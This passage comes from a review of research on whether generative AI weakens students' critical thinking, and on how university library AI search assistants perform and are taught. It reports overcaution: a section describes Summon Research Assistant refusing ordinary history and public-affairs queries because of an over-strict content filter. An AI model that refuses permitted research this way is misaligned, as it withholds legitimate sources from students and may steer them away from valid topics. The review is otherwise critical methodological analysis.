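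*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies in Wang and Fan's paper and in a similar one by Deng and colleagues, which found an average gain of 0.70 and has not been retracted. Wang and Fan's 51 articles included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a study with no comparison group and another meta-analysis. Deng and colleagues used 31 of the same articles, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

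Lawson and colleagues then checked whether the ChatGPT and comparison groups had received similar teaching, similar practice for the final test and the same amount of time. Only six of Deng and colleagues' 63 comparisons clearly met all three conditions, including the sunscreen experiment, in which ChatGPT users did worse. The number rises to 43 if studies that left out the necessary details are given the benefit of the doubt. Those studies were not necessarily unfair, but the missing details make their results hard to interpret.

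The review suggests several reasons why so many studies find gains:

- **Some students still had ChatGPT during the final test.** This happened in seven of the 63 comparisons. In one of them, a translation experiment, the ChatGPT group translated the test passage with ChatGPT while the others did it by hand.
- **The comparison group often got less help.** Teaching methods clearly differed in 19 comparisons, and in 18 of those the difference favoured ChatGPT. If only the ChatGPT group receives feedback on its essays, the feedback may deserve the credit, whoever or whatever wrote it.
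- **Some studies never tested learning.** In 14 comparisons the outcome was something else, often students' ratings of their own learning, confidence or motivation.

Lawson and colleagues set aside the comparisons that lacked a fair, direct test of learning. ChatGPT users still did better in 27 of the remaining 41 and worse in two, but only one of those 27 comparisons was clearly matched.

Structured teaching probably explains much of the rest. In many of these experiments, a teacher planned lessons around ChatGPT and told students what to use it for. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the gain depended on the teaching method and the length of the experiment. Short courses may also make a new tool look more effective than it is, because students may be more attentive while it is new and they take the final test before they have had time to forget much.

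A teacher may not care which part of an intervention helped her students. If ChatGPT lets her give 90 students feedback that she has no time to write, they benefit from the intervention as a whole. The librarians, however, worry about students who use a chatbot alone, with no lesson plan and a deadline the next morning, and most of these studies provide little evidence about such students.

### Scores with AI and scores without it

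Students can earn higher marks while using AI but lower marks later without it. Kosmyna and colleagues cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT raised students' essay scores but made no significant difference to how much they learned. *Learning Impacts*, a personal website, reports OECD figures in which students did better in practice and then worse in exams.

Two much bigger studies cover longer periods. Fortune (2026) describes research on 26,811 Chinese pupils aged about 12 to 18. FutureEd reports on a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues about an online mathematics tutoring system. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, appears to describe the same research, which it says covers 3.2 million interactions over ten years.

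| Who | With AI available | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, in Contractor and Reyes | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | Essays 0.24 standard deviations better a week later |
| Students in the OECD figures, as *Learning Impacts* relays them | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Chinese pupils, as Fortune reports | Homework scores 18% higher, in 30% less time | Monthly exam scores 20% lower within six months |
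| Mathematics students, as FutureEd reports | More word problems right when unsupervised | Fewer word problems right in supervised tests |

The Middlebury students are the exception in the table, and the only ones whose time limit left little to gain from finishing early. The Chinese pupils could use AI to finish their homework faster and then stop. Their exam scores fell mainly because of pupils who had AI complete the homework quickly and accurately, and scores were lowest after two years. If the reported falls are percentages of the marks, they are extraordinarily large. The pupils presumably also chose whether to use AI, and those already losing interest in school may have been the most eager to hand over their homework.

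Such explanations are less plausible for the mathematics study. Students did worse on word problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, but not on graphing problems, which were harder to enter. Disruption from the pandemic should have affected both. The size of the decline is less clear. FutureEd reports that correct answers to word problems on supervised tests fell from about 80% to about 60%, but also calls this a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer, which would lower 80% only to 75%.

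Studies of adults at work have mixed results too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools did substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another, senior patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not. The lawyers' results fit the argument that novices stand to lose the most from AI, or at least to gain the least. But a third study found that adults with less education kept some of their gains when they no longer had AI.

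### Critical thinking after a year or more

The two long studies track performance in school exams and mathematics, and neither tests whether students can judge a source or explain why two articles disagree. Those skills might decline along with exam scores, but a pupil can also get out of practice at algebra without getting worse at judging sources. Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment lasted four months, which is long for an experiment of this kind but short compared with a degree.

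A year-long experiment on critical thinking would be difficult to run because nearly all British undergraduates already use generative AI for assessed work, so few would stay in a no-AI group. Researchers could instead randomly assign seminar groups on the same course either to write their essays under supervision from printed articles or to write them at home with whatever tools they liked. Each spring, all the students would compare two unfamiliar studies by hand. The experiment would probably underestimate AI's effect, since the students would still use it for their other courses, but it would test the skill that librarians are worried about.

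## Questionnaires and interviews about AI use and critical thinking

In questionnaire studies, researchers ask people how much they use AI and how carefully they think, then check whether the answers are correlated, so they do not need a comparison group that goes without AI. In the best-known studies, heavy users report less careful thinking. It is much harder to tell whether AI made them think less carefully.

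### Gerlich's survey

Gerlich (2025) recruited 666 people in the UK through social media and surveyed them for *AI Tools in Society*. Only 28% were students and almost half had a doctorate, so the sample does not resemble a first-year class or the British public.

People who used AI tools more tended to rate their critical thinking lower. The paper gives the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next, without explaining the difference. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one. Either figure would be strong for this kind of research.

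The paper has other inconsistencies. In a *Correction* from September 2025, Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated the one before it, and said that his conclusions were unaffected. The new table still has the same education and gender figures as the table before it, although one covers critical thinking scores and the other covers how often people do activities that need deep thought. Gerlich also quotes two interviewees whom he describes as high school graduates, but nobody in the published breakdown of the sample has that level of education.

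The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The main question about AI use gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, not chatbots. The five questions about cognitive offloading are about things like Google searches and phone reminders, and none mentions AI. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale*, which describes a newer questionnaire for Chinese students, recommends asking which mental task a person hands to AI, since using AI to store a fact differs from delegating an argument to it.

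Gerlich measured critical thinking with eight self-ratings, such as how often people compare several sources and how confident they are at spotting fake news. He says the scale draws on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which is a skill test, but his published questionnaire contains no test questions. Dolan (2025) nevertheless wrote in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* that the survey included "performance-based evaluations". Gerlich found that people who say they use AI tools a lot also say they check and compare less, which is evidence about how they see their habits rather than about their ability.

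### Whether offloading explains the link

Gerlich also claims that offloading mediates much of the effect, meaning that AI use leads people to offload more, which weakens their critical thinking.

A mediation analysis estimates how much more offloading heavier AI users report, and how much lower critical thinking scores are among people who offload more than others with the same level of AI use. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the link between AI use and critical thinking that is attributed to offloading. In Gerlich's analysis, each extra point of AI use went with a critical thinking score 0.42 points lower. Offloading accounted for 0.25 points of that difference, or about 60%.

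The calculation assumes an order of events, but Gerlich's participants answered all the questions in one survey, so the data cannot show whether AI use, offloading or weak critical thinking came first. In a simple mediation model based on his second set of correlations, offloading accounts for 57% of the link if AI use comes first, and 53% if weak critical thinking comes first and leads people to offload and then to use AI. With the first set of correlations, the shares are 38% and 83%. These percentages are not evidence for either order, because both orders fit the same three correlations perfectly.

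Age could also be a common cause of all three, since younger people in the sample used AI more, offloaded more and rated their critical thinking lower. Gerlich says his regression controlled for demographic variables, but the only one in the published list of predictors is education, not age.

*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (Kırcaburun, 2026) has the same problem. It surveyed 441 Turkish-speaking and 218 English-speaking students and examined whether "epistemic laziness" helps explain the link between AI use and critical thinking. But students who dislike mental effort already have a good reason to use a chatbot, so the laziness may come before the AI use.

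### STEM students

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with a more suitable sample and better questions. In spring 2025, 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at five North American universities answered questions about generative AI and their own coursework. The paper first appeared in January 2026 as *Why Johnny Can't Think*.

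The researchers used established questionnaires for three habits:

- **Reflection** is noticing gaps in one's own understanding and working to close them.
- **Need for understanding** is the wish to know why a method works, not just how to carry it out.
- **Critical thinking** combines openness to other views with scepticism about evidence. The questions measure a disposition, not a skill.

Students who used AI more reported less reflection, critical thinking and need for understanding. A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would typically be 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection, 0.41 on critical thinking and 0.21 on need for understanding. Students who trusted AI more also used it more.

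The reported 95% confidence interval for the last of these results, 0.09 to 0.34, has the wrong sign. The paper's charts also show a decline, so the interval is probably missing its minus signs.

It is more puzzling that the model explains 65% of the differences in reflection between students. That is a large share for trust and AI use to account for, since teaching, curiosity and interest in the subject presumably matter too. Part of the explanation may be that students answered in a consistent style, for example by giving a self-critical answer to every question. Choudhuri and colleagues checked for this, but their main check flags a problem only if a single factor accounts for half of all the variation in the answers.

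Students who enjoy technology, tolerate risk and feel confident with computers appeared most vulnerable, though STEM teachers usually welcome these traits. The analysis mainly shows that such students use AI more and that heavy users report less engagement. It does not show that the same amount of chatbot use harms confident students more than nervous ones, as "vulnerable" suggests.

The pattern was also similar for students earlier and later in their degrees, and for those with more and less experience of AI. This is weak evidence against the expectation that novices are most at risk, although splitting 299 students into groups could easily hide a modest difference.

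Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may enter a "cognitive debt cycle", in which AI use weakens their habits and weaker habits make them rely on AI more. They acknowledge that a survey at one point in time can show only associations. A cycle is especially hard to detect in such a survey because each factor must affect the other over time.

### Different kinds of user in China

These averages may hide large differences between students. For *When Thinking Is Outsourced* (2026), Si, Qi and colleagues surveyed 353 students in February 2025, about half of them in Beijing. They sorted the students into four groups by type of AI use, from simple questions and translation to long exchanges in which the chatbot plays a critic or mentor.

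The simple users, 25% of the sample, reported the smallest gains in critical thinking and the most dependence on AI (an average of 3.64 out of 5). The "critical co-thinkers", 16% of the sample, reported the largest gains and the least dependence (2.68). Students who combined several AI tools reported more dependence than those who mainly held long conversations with one tool.

Students' motivation for using AI predicted their dependence on it better than how often they used it, which did not predict dependence once the researchers accounted for other factors. Students who used AI out of curiosity reported less dependence than those who used it to finish quickly and get better grades. If this is right, teachers can learn little about dependence from the hours students spend with a chatbot, and a ban that halves those hours might not change it much.

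The study's best-known finding is a "high depth–high dependence" group of students who use AI in sophisticated ways but still depend on it. This group made up 26% of the sample, but Si and colleagues defined it as everyone above the middle score on both scales, and about a quarter of students would meet that definition even if depth and dependence were unrelated. Across the whole sample, more sophisticated use was associated with slightly more dependence. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the four groups, in which the most sophisticated users were the least dependent.

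The scales also measure more than their names suggest. Three of the eight questions about "critical thinking gains" concern efficiency, such as saving time on assignments. The dependence scale includes anxiety about one's own thinking, and 31% of students worried that relying too much on AI was weakening theirs. A thoughtful student might worry about this because she monitors her own thinking.

Si and colleagues acknowledge these limits and point out that the critical co-thinkers may have been better thinkers before they used AI.

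Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, a survey of 589 students and early-career workers. In dependent offloading, people let AI do the core thinking, while in autonomous offloading they use its output to develop their own thinking. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so the same person may do both. Dependent offloading was associated with lower motivation and poorer self-rated thinking, and autonomous offloading with the opposite. Both brought similar immediate benefits, so students may not notice which one they are doing.

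### What students say they hand over

Interviews can show what a rating of 4 out of 5 for dependence means in practice. For *Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education*, Roy and Jony (2026) interviewed 12 students at a university in Bangladesh for 35 to 40 minutes each. They chose students who had used AI in their studies for at least two years.

These students rely on AI especially at the start of an assignment. One asks AI for an outline first and feels that "it does the main thinking part". Another pastes in long readings and reads the summary instead of reading the text line by line. A third used to search different sources and compare them, but no longer feels as curious once a chatbot has listed some points.

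Students still do the later, smaller tasks themselves, such as rewording, rearranging the material and adjusting an outline to their own requirements. They mostly check information only when they suspect it is wrong. One student rarely goes back to books or journals "unless something feels clearly doubtful". These accounts are some of the most direct testimony that students open fewer sources and engage less with what they read.

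Several students were uneasy about this. One felt after submitting an assignment that the ideas were not fully their own. Another was afraid that "slowly my own voice will disappear".

Students at two UK universities reported similar uses and worries in a study by Cena, McParland and colleagues, who held six focus groups with 28 psychology students, mostly postgraduates. Price (2026) reprints the study's abstract in *Studying with GenAI*. A conference version of *Studying with GenAI* (2025) gives the researchers' affiliations as Queen's University Belfast and the University of Glasgow.

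The students used AI to summarise material, clarify complex ideas and make writing easier. They valued it for accessibility and for managing their time, but worried about plagiarism and reduced critical thinking. Inconsistent guidance made many anxious about breaking the rules. Some thought using AI was unethical, especially in group work, where one student's use of it affects everybody's mark.

Many students try to maintain the distinction in the title of another British study, Klyshbekova and Forsberg's *Learning to use AI to help us but not to do it for us*. The Bangladeshi interviews suggest that this distinction is hard to maintain. A student may regard an AI-generated outline as help even if she would once have considered planning the essay the main part of the work.

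The interviews have an advantage over one-off surveys because students can describe how their habits changed. But the interviews rely on memory, and the interviewers asked directly how AI had changed the way students think. Someone who has heard for two years that ChatGPT makes people lazy may blame AI for ordinary tiredness or boredom. Roy and Jony also recruited only active users, so nobody could describe becoming less curious without using a chatbot. They accept that they recorded experiences and did not measure declines.

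### How the same correlation can arise without harm

Suppose 100 strong students score 80 on a critical thinking test and 100 weaker students score 60. AI has no effect on anyone's skill, but the weaker students find it more useful, so 70 of them become heavy users, compared with 30 of the strong students.

| | Strong students | Weaker students | Average test score | Average self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
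| Heavy AI users | 30 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| Light AI users | 70 | 30 | 74 | 74 |

Heavy users score 8 points lower on the test, although AI has harmed nobody. In the last column, light users rate themselves accurately, but heavy users feel guilty about relying on AI and rate themselves 4 points below their true score, which widens the gap to 12 points. The correlation between heavy use and self-rated thinking is then −0.55, between Gerlich's two figures.

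Real students vary far more than those in this example, which would weaken the correlation, so Gerlich's result may not have arisen this way. Still, the example shows that a correlation of that size is not, by itself, evidence of harm.

Both assumptions are plausible. Gerlich told Dolan that his results are correlations and that other factors may contribute. Dolan adds that weaker thinkers may be more inclined to rely on AI. The Bangladeshi students' guilt could easily lower their self-ratings.

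Selection could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Among 250 British undergraduates, Klyshbekova and Forsberg found that those with higher self-esteem were more likely to use AI for assignments. The heavy users in Choudhuri and colleagues' study were confident with computers. If confident students are also more able on average, heavy users would have started with an advantage, and a simple comparison could hide harm from AI use.

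Overlapping questions can also create a correlation. PsyPost's *How the thoughtless use of artificial intelligence harms college students* describes Zhao and Gu's survey of 487 undergraduates in China. The survey measured "thoughtless" AI use partly by whether students agreed with the statement "I feel that generative AI is more capable than I am". It also measured students' confidence in their academic ability. A student with little confidence will tend to agree with the statement and score low on confidence, whether or not using AI has affected her confidence.

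### Self-ratings and tested skill

Students can also overrate themselves. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a study by Kreijkes and colleagues in which secondary school pupils who relied on AI-generated notes found the work easier but remembered less than pupils who wrote their own. In research by Prather and colleagues, students who used AI tools were more confident and finished faster, yet had trouble explaining their own solutions.

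Self-reports may therefore overstate both the benefits and the harms of AI. Students may mistake ease for learning when asked how much AI has helped them, which is a reason to doubt the gains reported in China. They may also report more harm than a test would find when asked whether they depend on AI. The Middlebury students, for example, wrote slightly better essays without help a week after being allowed to use AI.

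Testing students solves part of the problem with self-ratings, because a student's guilt about AI can't change which answers are correct. Dziubanovska and Maslii, in *Machine Learning for Predictive Evaluation of Students' Interactions with AI-Generated Content*, gave 210 economics students the Watson–Glaser test, which asks people to judge arguments and inferences. But if weaker students use AI more, heavy users will score lower than light users on a test, just as they would on a self-rating, even if AI use didn't cause the difference.

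Students' reports of their AI use also need checking. In a study by Nasr, Tu and colleagues, *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI ChatGPT on Critical Thinking*, 40 students completed a survey and six also shared their ChatGPT conversations. Six are far too few to establish a pattern, but conversations can show whether a student who says she uses AI "to clarify ideas" asks it questions or pastes in the assignment.

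### Designs that could separate the explanations

Following the same students over time would separate the explanations much better than another single survey.

| What researchers would measure | If AI reduces skill | If weaker students choose AI | If heavy users underrate themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores before students become heavy users | No gap | Future heavy users already score lower | No gap |
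| The same test two years later | Heavy users have fallen behind | The gap is about the same | No gap |
| Self-ratings two years later | Lower, like the test scores | Lower, like the test scores | Lower, unlike the test scores |

More than one explanation may be true, in which case heavy users would start slightly behind and then fall further back.

A survey can track change over time only if it repeats the same measures. Zhu and colleagues ran their survey in three waves but measured the surrender of judgement to AI only in the second. They could not see whether anyone surrendered more judgement over time, and they say that this would take repeated measurements of the same people. Researchers would need to measure AI use and test students' skill in every wave to see whether a student's skill falls after she starts using AI more, or whether she turns to AI after falling behind.

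A student who loses interest in her degree may use AI more and think less about her reading in the same term, without either causing the other. Randomly assigning students to use AI or not avoids this problem, at least for a single task. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students wrote essays with help from either ChatGPT or a human expert. The essays were about equally good, but the ChatGPT users did much less to monitor and direct their own thinking.

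To study habits that form over a year, researchers could randomly offer half of a first-year class a free subscription to a better chatbot and leave the other half to use whatever they already had. Everyone would take the same critical thinking test, without AI, in October and again in June. The comparison would work only if the offer substantially changed how much students used AI, and it might not, because so many good chatbots are already free.

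## Trials of library AI assistants and library teaching

Universities are already giving AI tools to whole campuses, but not in a way that would show how the tools affect students' thinking. In September 2026, Florida State University announced an AI Research Assistant in its library's discovery service (*New AI Research Assistant Makes Finding Sources Simple*, 2026). The agency that maintains it runs a shared catalogue for 1.3 million people. Some librarians teach classes in which students test a chatbot against library sources. Trials of these tools and classes have mostly measured the quality of search results or how students feel, and rarely what students can do afterwards.

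### How an AI search assistant works

Most of the AI assistants in university libraries are additions to products the libraries already had. Primo Research Assistant and Summon Research Assistant are part of discovery services from Ex Libris, a Clarivate company, and the Primo version comes at no extra cost. Clarivate also offers Web of Science Research Assistant and ProQuest Research Assistant, Elsevier has Scopus AI, and EBSCO has AI features in its databases. Elicit, Consensus, Scite and Undermind are separate products that search scholarly literature.

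Suppose the psychology student asks Primo Research Assistant whether later school start times improve teenagers' grades. Tay, in *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, pieced together the process from documentation and his own tests:

1. A language model writes ten variations on her question, perhaps including "delayed start and academic achievement", and joins them to the original with the word OR.
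2. The system runs this long search in the Central Discovery Index, Ex Libris's database of records for articles, books and other material.
3. It takes the top 30 results and reorders them by how closely their meaning matches her question.
4. The model writes its overview from the abstracts of five sources and links to them.

Web of Science Research Assistant lists synonyms for each concept in the question and combines them into one search. Running that search in the ordinary database produces the same eight results in the same order. Scopus AI runs a keyword search and a search by meaning at the same time and merges the results, which makes it hard to tell why a particular article appears.

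All three tools display the keyword search that the model wrote. A student who typed "grades" could notice "academic achievement" in that search and use it in her next one. An assistant might therefore teach some of the vocabulary that students otherwise pick up by trial and error. The student could also ignore the keyword search and read only the overview.

### How good the results are

Librarians at the University of California San Diego tested an early version of the Primo assistant on questions that students had sent to the library about general writing assignments. Goldman, Turnbow and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Quality of the Primo AI Research Assistant* that only 55% of the results passed. On a scale from 0 to 3, the sources averaged 2.7 for the type of information they offered but 1.65 for relevance, where a score of 2 meant that three or four of the five sources were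 on topic. When the librarians entered the same question five times, they got inconsistent results. They advised against turning the tool on for this purpose in its current state.

The early version of the assistant excluded news and material from several providers, including Elsevier, JSTOR and the APA, which publishes many psychology journals. These gaps could badly affect an essay on sleep and grades, even though the assistant's overview of five other articles might still look complete. The early version also could not limit results by date or source type. Ex Libris has since added such filters, and HKUST Library's *Emerging AI Tools for Literature Review* tells students to use them.

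In *AI-Infused Discovery Environments*, Galbreath, England and colleagues (2025) started with 103 searches that had found nothing in Washington State University's library discovery service. They judged 46.3% of the AI assistant's sources relevant, compared with 45.6% of those from the ordinary search, and concluded that the assistant was neither a clear advance nor a decline. But WSU Libraries says the comparison was with searches that librarians had created. If so, the assistant did about as well as a librarian on searches that had originally failed, a better result than the conclusion suggests. Few titles appeared in both sets of results, so a student who uses only one method will miss relevant sources.

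The assistant has less of an advantage over other AI tools. In *Comparing Primo Research Assistant to Other Academic AI Search Tools*, Wenzler (2025) put 11 real student questions to the assistant and several other tools, then scored the sources for relevance, quality, credibility, recency and variety. Claude, a general chatbot, averaged 17.2, followed by Consensus (16.7), Elicit (16.0) and the Primo assistant (15.5). The order could easily change in another test, because there were so few questions and the scores relied on Wenzler's own judgement. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the library's assistant finds better sources than a good chatbot.

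Early chatbots fabricated references, whereas the assistant starts with records of real works but can misdescribe them in its overviews. Galbreath and colleagues found the overviews mostly helpful, though they sometimes misrepresented how a source related to the topic. *Implementation of Primo Research Assistant at University of Manitoba Libraries* (Xuan, 2025) reports that evaluators found some answers "confidently wrong or incomplete". The tool gave a good account of the origins of German art songs, but when asked how a Manitoba river diversion had affected Indigenous communities, it relied mainly on one e-book from 2002 and missed more recent research and the library's own printed material. A student who didn't know the subject would have little reason to suspect these omissions.

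Answers can also change from one day to the next. When Tay repeated a question in informal tests, Primo and Web of Science wrote a different search about one time in five, and Scopus AI did so about half the time. This variation is a minor nuisance for a first-year essay but a serious problem for a systematic review, which other researchers must be able to repeat.

Most of these evaluations used versions from 2024 or 2025. An Illinois library consortium surveyed its members soon after the Primo assistant's release in September 2024, and most of the 26 respondents thought it was not ready (CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*). Some weaknesses may come from the design rather than the age of the model. In June 2026, Tay (2026) tested how well AI helps users find the right database. He compared an AI that searches again when it finds nothing with a Primo feature that turns each question into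 a single search, and concluded that the single search had limited success.

### Topics the assistant refused

In spring 2025, Summon Research Assistant refused to answer questions about some ordinary academic subjects. Jay Singley, who works in a library for high school students, tested sensitive topics systematically after other librarians reported errors. *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question* (Singley, 2025) lists the failed searches, including "lynching in the united states", "Rwandan genocide", "january 6" and "covid data".

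Ex Libris said that its AI provider's safeguards had blocked the questions, so the library may still have had material on these subjects. The company suggested different wording, such as "tulsa black wall street" for the 1921 massacre in Tulsa. *When AI Shadowbans Research* (McKissock, 2025) traces the problem to a content filter in Azure OpenAI, the service behind the assistant, and reports that a change to the filter's settings had resolved it by September.

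Singley was nearly certain that a student who saw the error would change topic without telling anyone. This prediction is plausible because students may take "we couldn't generate an answer" to mean that no sources exist. In that case, the library's own tool would have led them away from its collection. A librarian can check for such failures by running the same question through the ordinary search.

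### Whether students open the sources

Relevant results are of little use to students who read only the overview. The main figures on what people do after reading it come from companies that sell the tools.

EBSCO claims that AI features increase the use of full text. Its *AI Impacts on User Research Behavior* (2026) compares people who used these features over 30 days with other active users. Those who used EBSCO's article summaries or plain-language search were 20% to 40% more likely to open the full text, and their sessions were two to three times as long. EBSCO concludes that "Users are not using AI to take shortcuts."

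The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because people chose whether to use the features, and someone who asks for a summary of an article is probably already interested in it. Longer sessions also give people more chances to open something, whether or not they use AI.

**ProQuest** (2026) reports that people who reach a document are 31% more likely to scroll through the full text when its assistant is visible, and 40% more likely to take an action such as citing, saving or downloading it. This comparison is somewhat better than EBSCO's because it includes users who don't click on the assistant. But libraries that turn the assistant on may differ from those that don't, and the figures leave out students who never reached the document. People who opened the AI summaries in full were 76% more likely to take such actions, but they chose to open them, so this figure has the same problem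 as EBSCO's data.

COUNTER's impression that usage fell more at libraries with licensed AI tools seems to contradict what both companies report. All three could be right if many casual readers need only the AI summaries, while those who go on to the articles use them more. The companies could test this by showing the assistant in a random half of sessions and counting how many articles people open in each half.

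Libraries can't easily run trials of AI assistants themselves, and some can't see how much their users rely on the assistant. In *Usage Statistics for Summon Research Assistant*, a library asks Ex Libris to add usage reports because it can't tell how close it is to the daily limit of 10,000 searches. Washington State has begun a usability study with students and staff, which may show how new students use the assistant but not whether they learn more from it.

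### Classes that test a chatbot

Librarians can also teach students to use AI tools more carefully. *Do We Need Something More Than Information Literacy?*, by Bull and Augustine, describes several attempts to do this.

In an activity by Boyle (2025), students work in groups to research one topic with a library database, then a search engine, and then a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. They record and compare the results and identify each tool's strengths and weaknesses.

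For the question about school start times, the database might return a list of studies, including two that disagree. The search engine might return a news story and a campaign group's website. The chatbot might write that the evidence is "mixed" and link to a few sources. A group then has to open the studies to find out whether "mixed" is fair and why the results differ. Students practise the comparison that a chatbot would otherwise do for them if the teacher requires that step, but they practise very little of it if they only list which tool was fastest and easiest.

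Johnson and colleagues (2024) first taught a traditional library session. In a follow-up, students checked the facts in text that ChatGPT had written for a task like an in-class assignment and tried to find its sources. Afterward, they felt more confident about searching for and evaluating information. That confidence is useful, particularly for students who find databases intimidating, but it doesn't measure skill, and a student who has caught one obvious error may overestimate their ability to find others.

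Such exercises also need updating as chatbots improve. In 2023, James and Filgo suggested having students ask ChatGPT for citations and then evaluate them, but did not test this in class. With a current chatbot that searches the web, every reference may be real, and students might conclude that checking is unnecessary. A better exercise now would be to have students check a chatbot's claim against a real article that does not support it.

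Teaching students about AI's faults doesn't necessarily put them off using it. Carroll and Borycz taught engineering, biology and technology classes about five of these faults, including incomplete and inconsistent answers. Lewis, Cline and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Library* that more students were interested in using AI afterwards. The students may have become better at using it or simply more enthusiastic.

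| Teaching | What researchers measured | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Boyle's comparison of three tools | No measured result described | None described |
| Johnson and colleagues' checking exercise | Confidence | None described |
| Carroll and Borycz's classes on AI's faults | Interest in using AI | None described |
| Michigan's chemistry essays | Mistakes left in the final references | None |
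| Hong and colleagues' lessons on what to delegate | Critical thinking | Yes |

Many students in the Michigan project left mistakes they had been told to correct, which shows the risk of relying on confidence or good intentions. Hong and colleagues' experiment had the most encouraging result in the table, but it taught students which tasks to hand over to AI rather than how to search a library.

A library could run a fair trial with ordinary resources by randomly assigning half of a course's seminar groups to the three-tool class and the other half to a standard database class. A month later, all the students would receive an AI-written paragraph with four real references and have to find the claim that its source does not support. This would measure their skill at checking sources rather than their opinion of the class.

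### Gerlich's experiment on structured prompting

Gerlich, whose survey linked AI use to lower self-rated critical thinking, also tested whether people reason better when they follow a set procedure for using ChatGPT. For *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025), he recruited 150 people, ranging from secondary school pupils to working professionals, with 50 each in Germany, Switzerland and the UK.

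Each person answered the question "What are the advantages and disadvantages of democracy?" three times in one session of 60 to 75 minutes. They answered once alone, once with ChatGPT but no instructions, and once with ChatGPT and a five-step procedure. In the five-step procedure, they first considered how they would answer by themselves. They then asked ChatGPT for facts only, wrote their argument in their own words, asked ChatGPT what they had missed, and revised the answer. Staff watched their screens and intervened if someone asked ChatGPT to write the argument.

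Three experts scored the 450 answers without knowing how people had produced them. They rated five qualities, including logical coherence, depth of reasoning and recognition of counterarguments. Gerlich also had ChatGPT answer the question by itself.

| Who answered | Average score out of 30 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 18.35 |
| People with ChatGPT, no instructions | 20.91 |
| ChatGPT by itself | About 23 |
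| People with ChatGPT, following the procedure | 26.15 |

The guided answers were much better, but this does not show that people had become better thinkers, because Gerlich reports no later test without AI. The guided scores also partly reflect ChatGPT's work, since the procedure told people to ask it for missing points and counterarguments, and the experts gave marks for counterarguments.

Practice may also explain part of the gain. The paper states in one place that the order of the three versions varied between people, and in another that everyone worked alone first, then with ChatGPT, and then with the procedure. If the second account is right, the guided answer was each person's third attempt at the same question within about an hour.

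The paper's abstract says that unguided use of AI did not improve the quality of reasoning, yet answers written with unguided AI scored 2.56 points higher than those people wrote alone, a statistically significant difference. ChatGPT alone scored even higher, but the paper's main statistical test appears to include only one of its answers, which is far too few to show that unguided users made ChatGPT's answer worse.

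Gerlich also concludes that the procedure reduced cognitive offloading. Participants rated their offloading only once, in a questionnaire after all three versions, so the ratings cannot show that they offloaded less in one version than in another. The interviews are more helpful. One participant said, "I thought I was just double-checking facts", but had kept ChatGPT's whole answer. Others found the guided version harder and more stimulating.

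The procedure is still sensible to teach because it has students think before they see an AI answer. To find out whether it builds skill, Gerlich could teach it to a random half of the participants and, a few weeks later, give everyone a new question to answer without ChatGPT. Gerlich could also check whether people follow the procedure at home, when nobody is watching their screens.

### Librarians' time and training

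Many librarians already talk about AI in class. In May and June 2024, Lewis and colleagues surveyed American librarians, including 71 who support science and engineering. Of those, 66% had brought AI into their classes and 35% had taught a session specifically about it. But 42% said their university had issued no formal guidance on AI, and only about 9% said it had.

Their comments suggest why the rest held back. One librarian had "very limited time in classrooms" and considered AI a big topic. Another felt unprepared, had no encouragement from senior staff and found discussing AI almost taboo. Some objected on principle and did not want the library to appear to promote AI. Training would help the librarian who felt unprepared, but not those who objected or had only an hour with a class.

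A year later, Bull and Augustine surveyed 92 American librarians who teach. About 70% were interested in including AI in their classes, and 21% had little or no interest. Only 23% said that AI usually or always came up when they planned a session with a lecturer. When lecturers asked for AI to be covered, the most common requests were for ethics (67%) and AI's limitations (60%). Both subjects are important, but a class can cover them without having students compare sources.

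Both surveys recruited volunteers through professional mailing lists, so librarians with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. The earlier survey is more than two years old, and more universities have probably issued guidance since then.

Online guides can reach students who never have a library class. In *Promoting AI literacy through U.S. academic libraries*, Ru and Tang (2025) analysed guides downloaded in June 2024 from 70 American libraries. Most covered basic tools and responsible use, often with limited technical depth, and Ru and Tang recommend more consistent training for librarians. In *AI academic search needs better frameworks for understanding and evaluation*, Tay complains that most librarians' commentary on AI search consists of warnings and impressions. Students cannot learn from a general warning how many sources an assistant has used, or whether it used full articles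 or only abstracts.

### Building AI into the library or keeping some work unaided

The practical case for building AI into the library is that students will use it anyway. Dilinika (2026), in *Teaching Students to Think Critically About AI*, argues that restricting access is neither feasible nor practical. A library assistant at least starts with records of real works, and it may find sources for a student whose own search found nothing. Giving every student a good assistant could also make access fairer. Tay worries that if students connect their own AI models to library databases, those with better models will get better results, creating a new inequality.

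But students may not switch to library AI assistants. In EBSCO's February 2025 survey of 300 American students, use of general AI tools averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always), while use of AI inside research platforms averaged 2.1. Nearly half had never used AI inside a research platform. Libraries have since added many more AI features, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, if ChatGPT finds sources that are about as relevant, libraries will have to offer something else, such as direct access to articles behind paywalls. Library assistants don't always guarantee that access. The Summon assistant originally searched material that a student's library might not hold, though Ex Libris added an option in June 2025 to limit results to the library's own collection.

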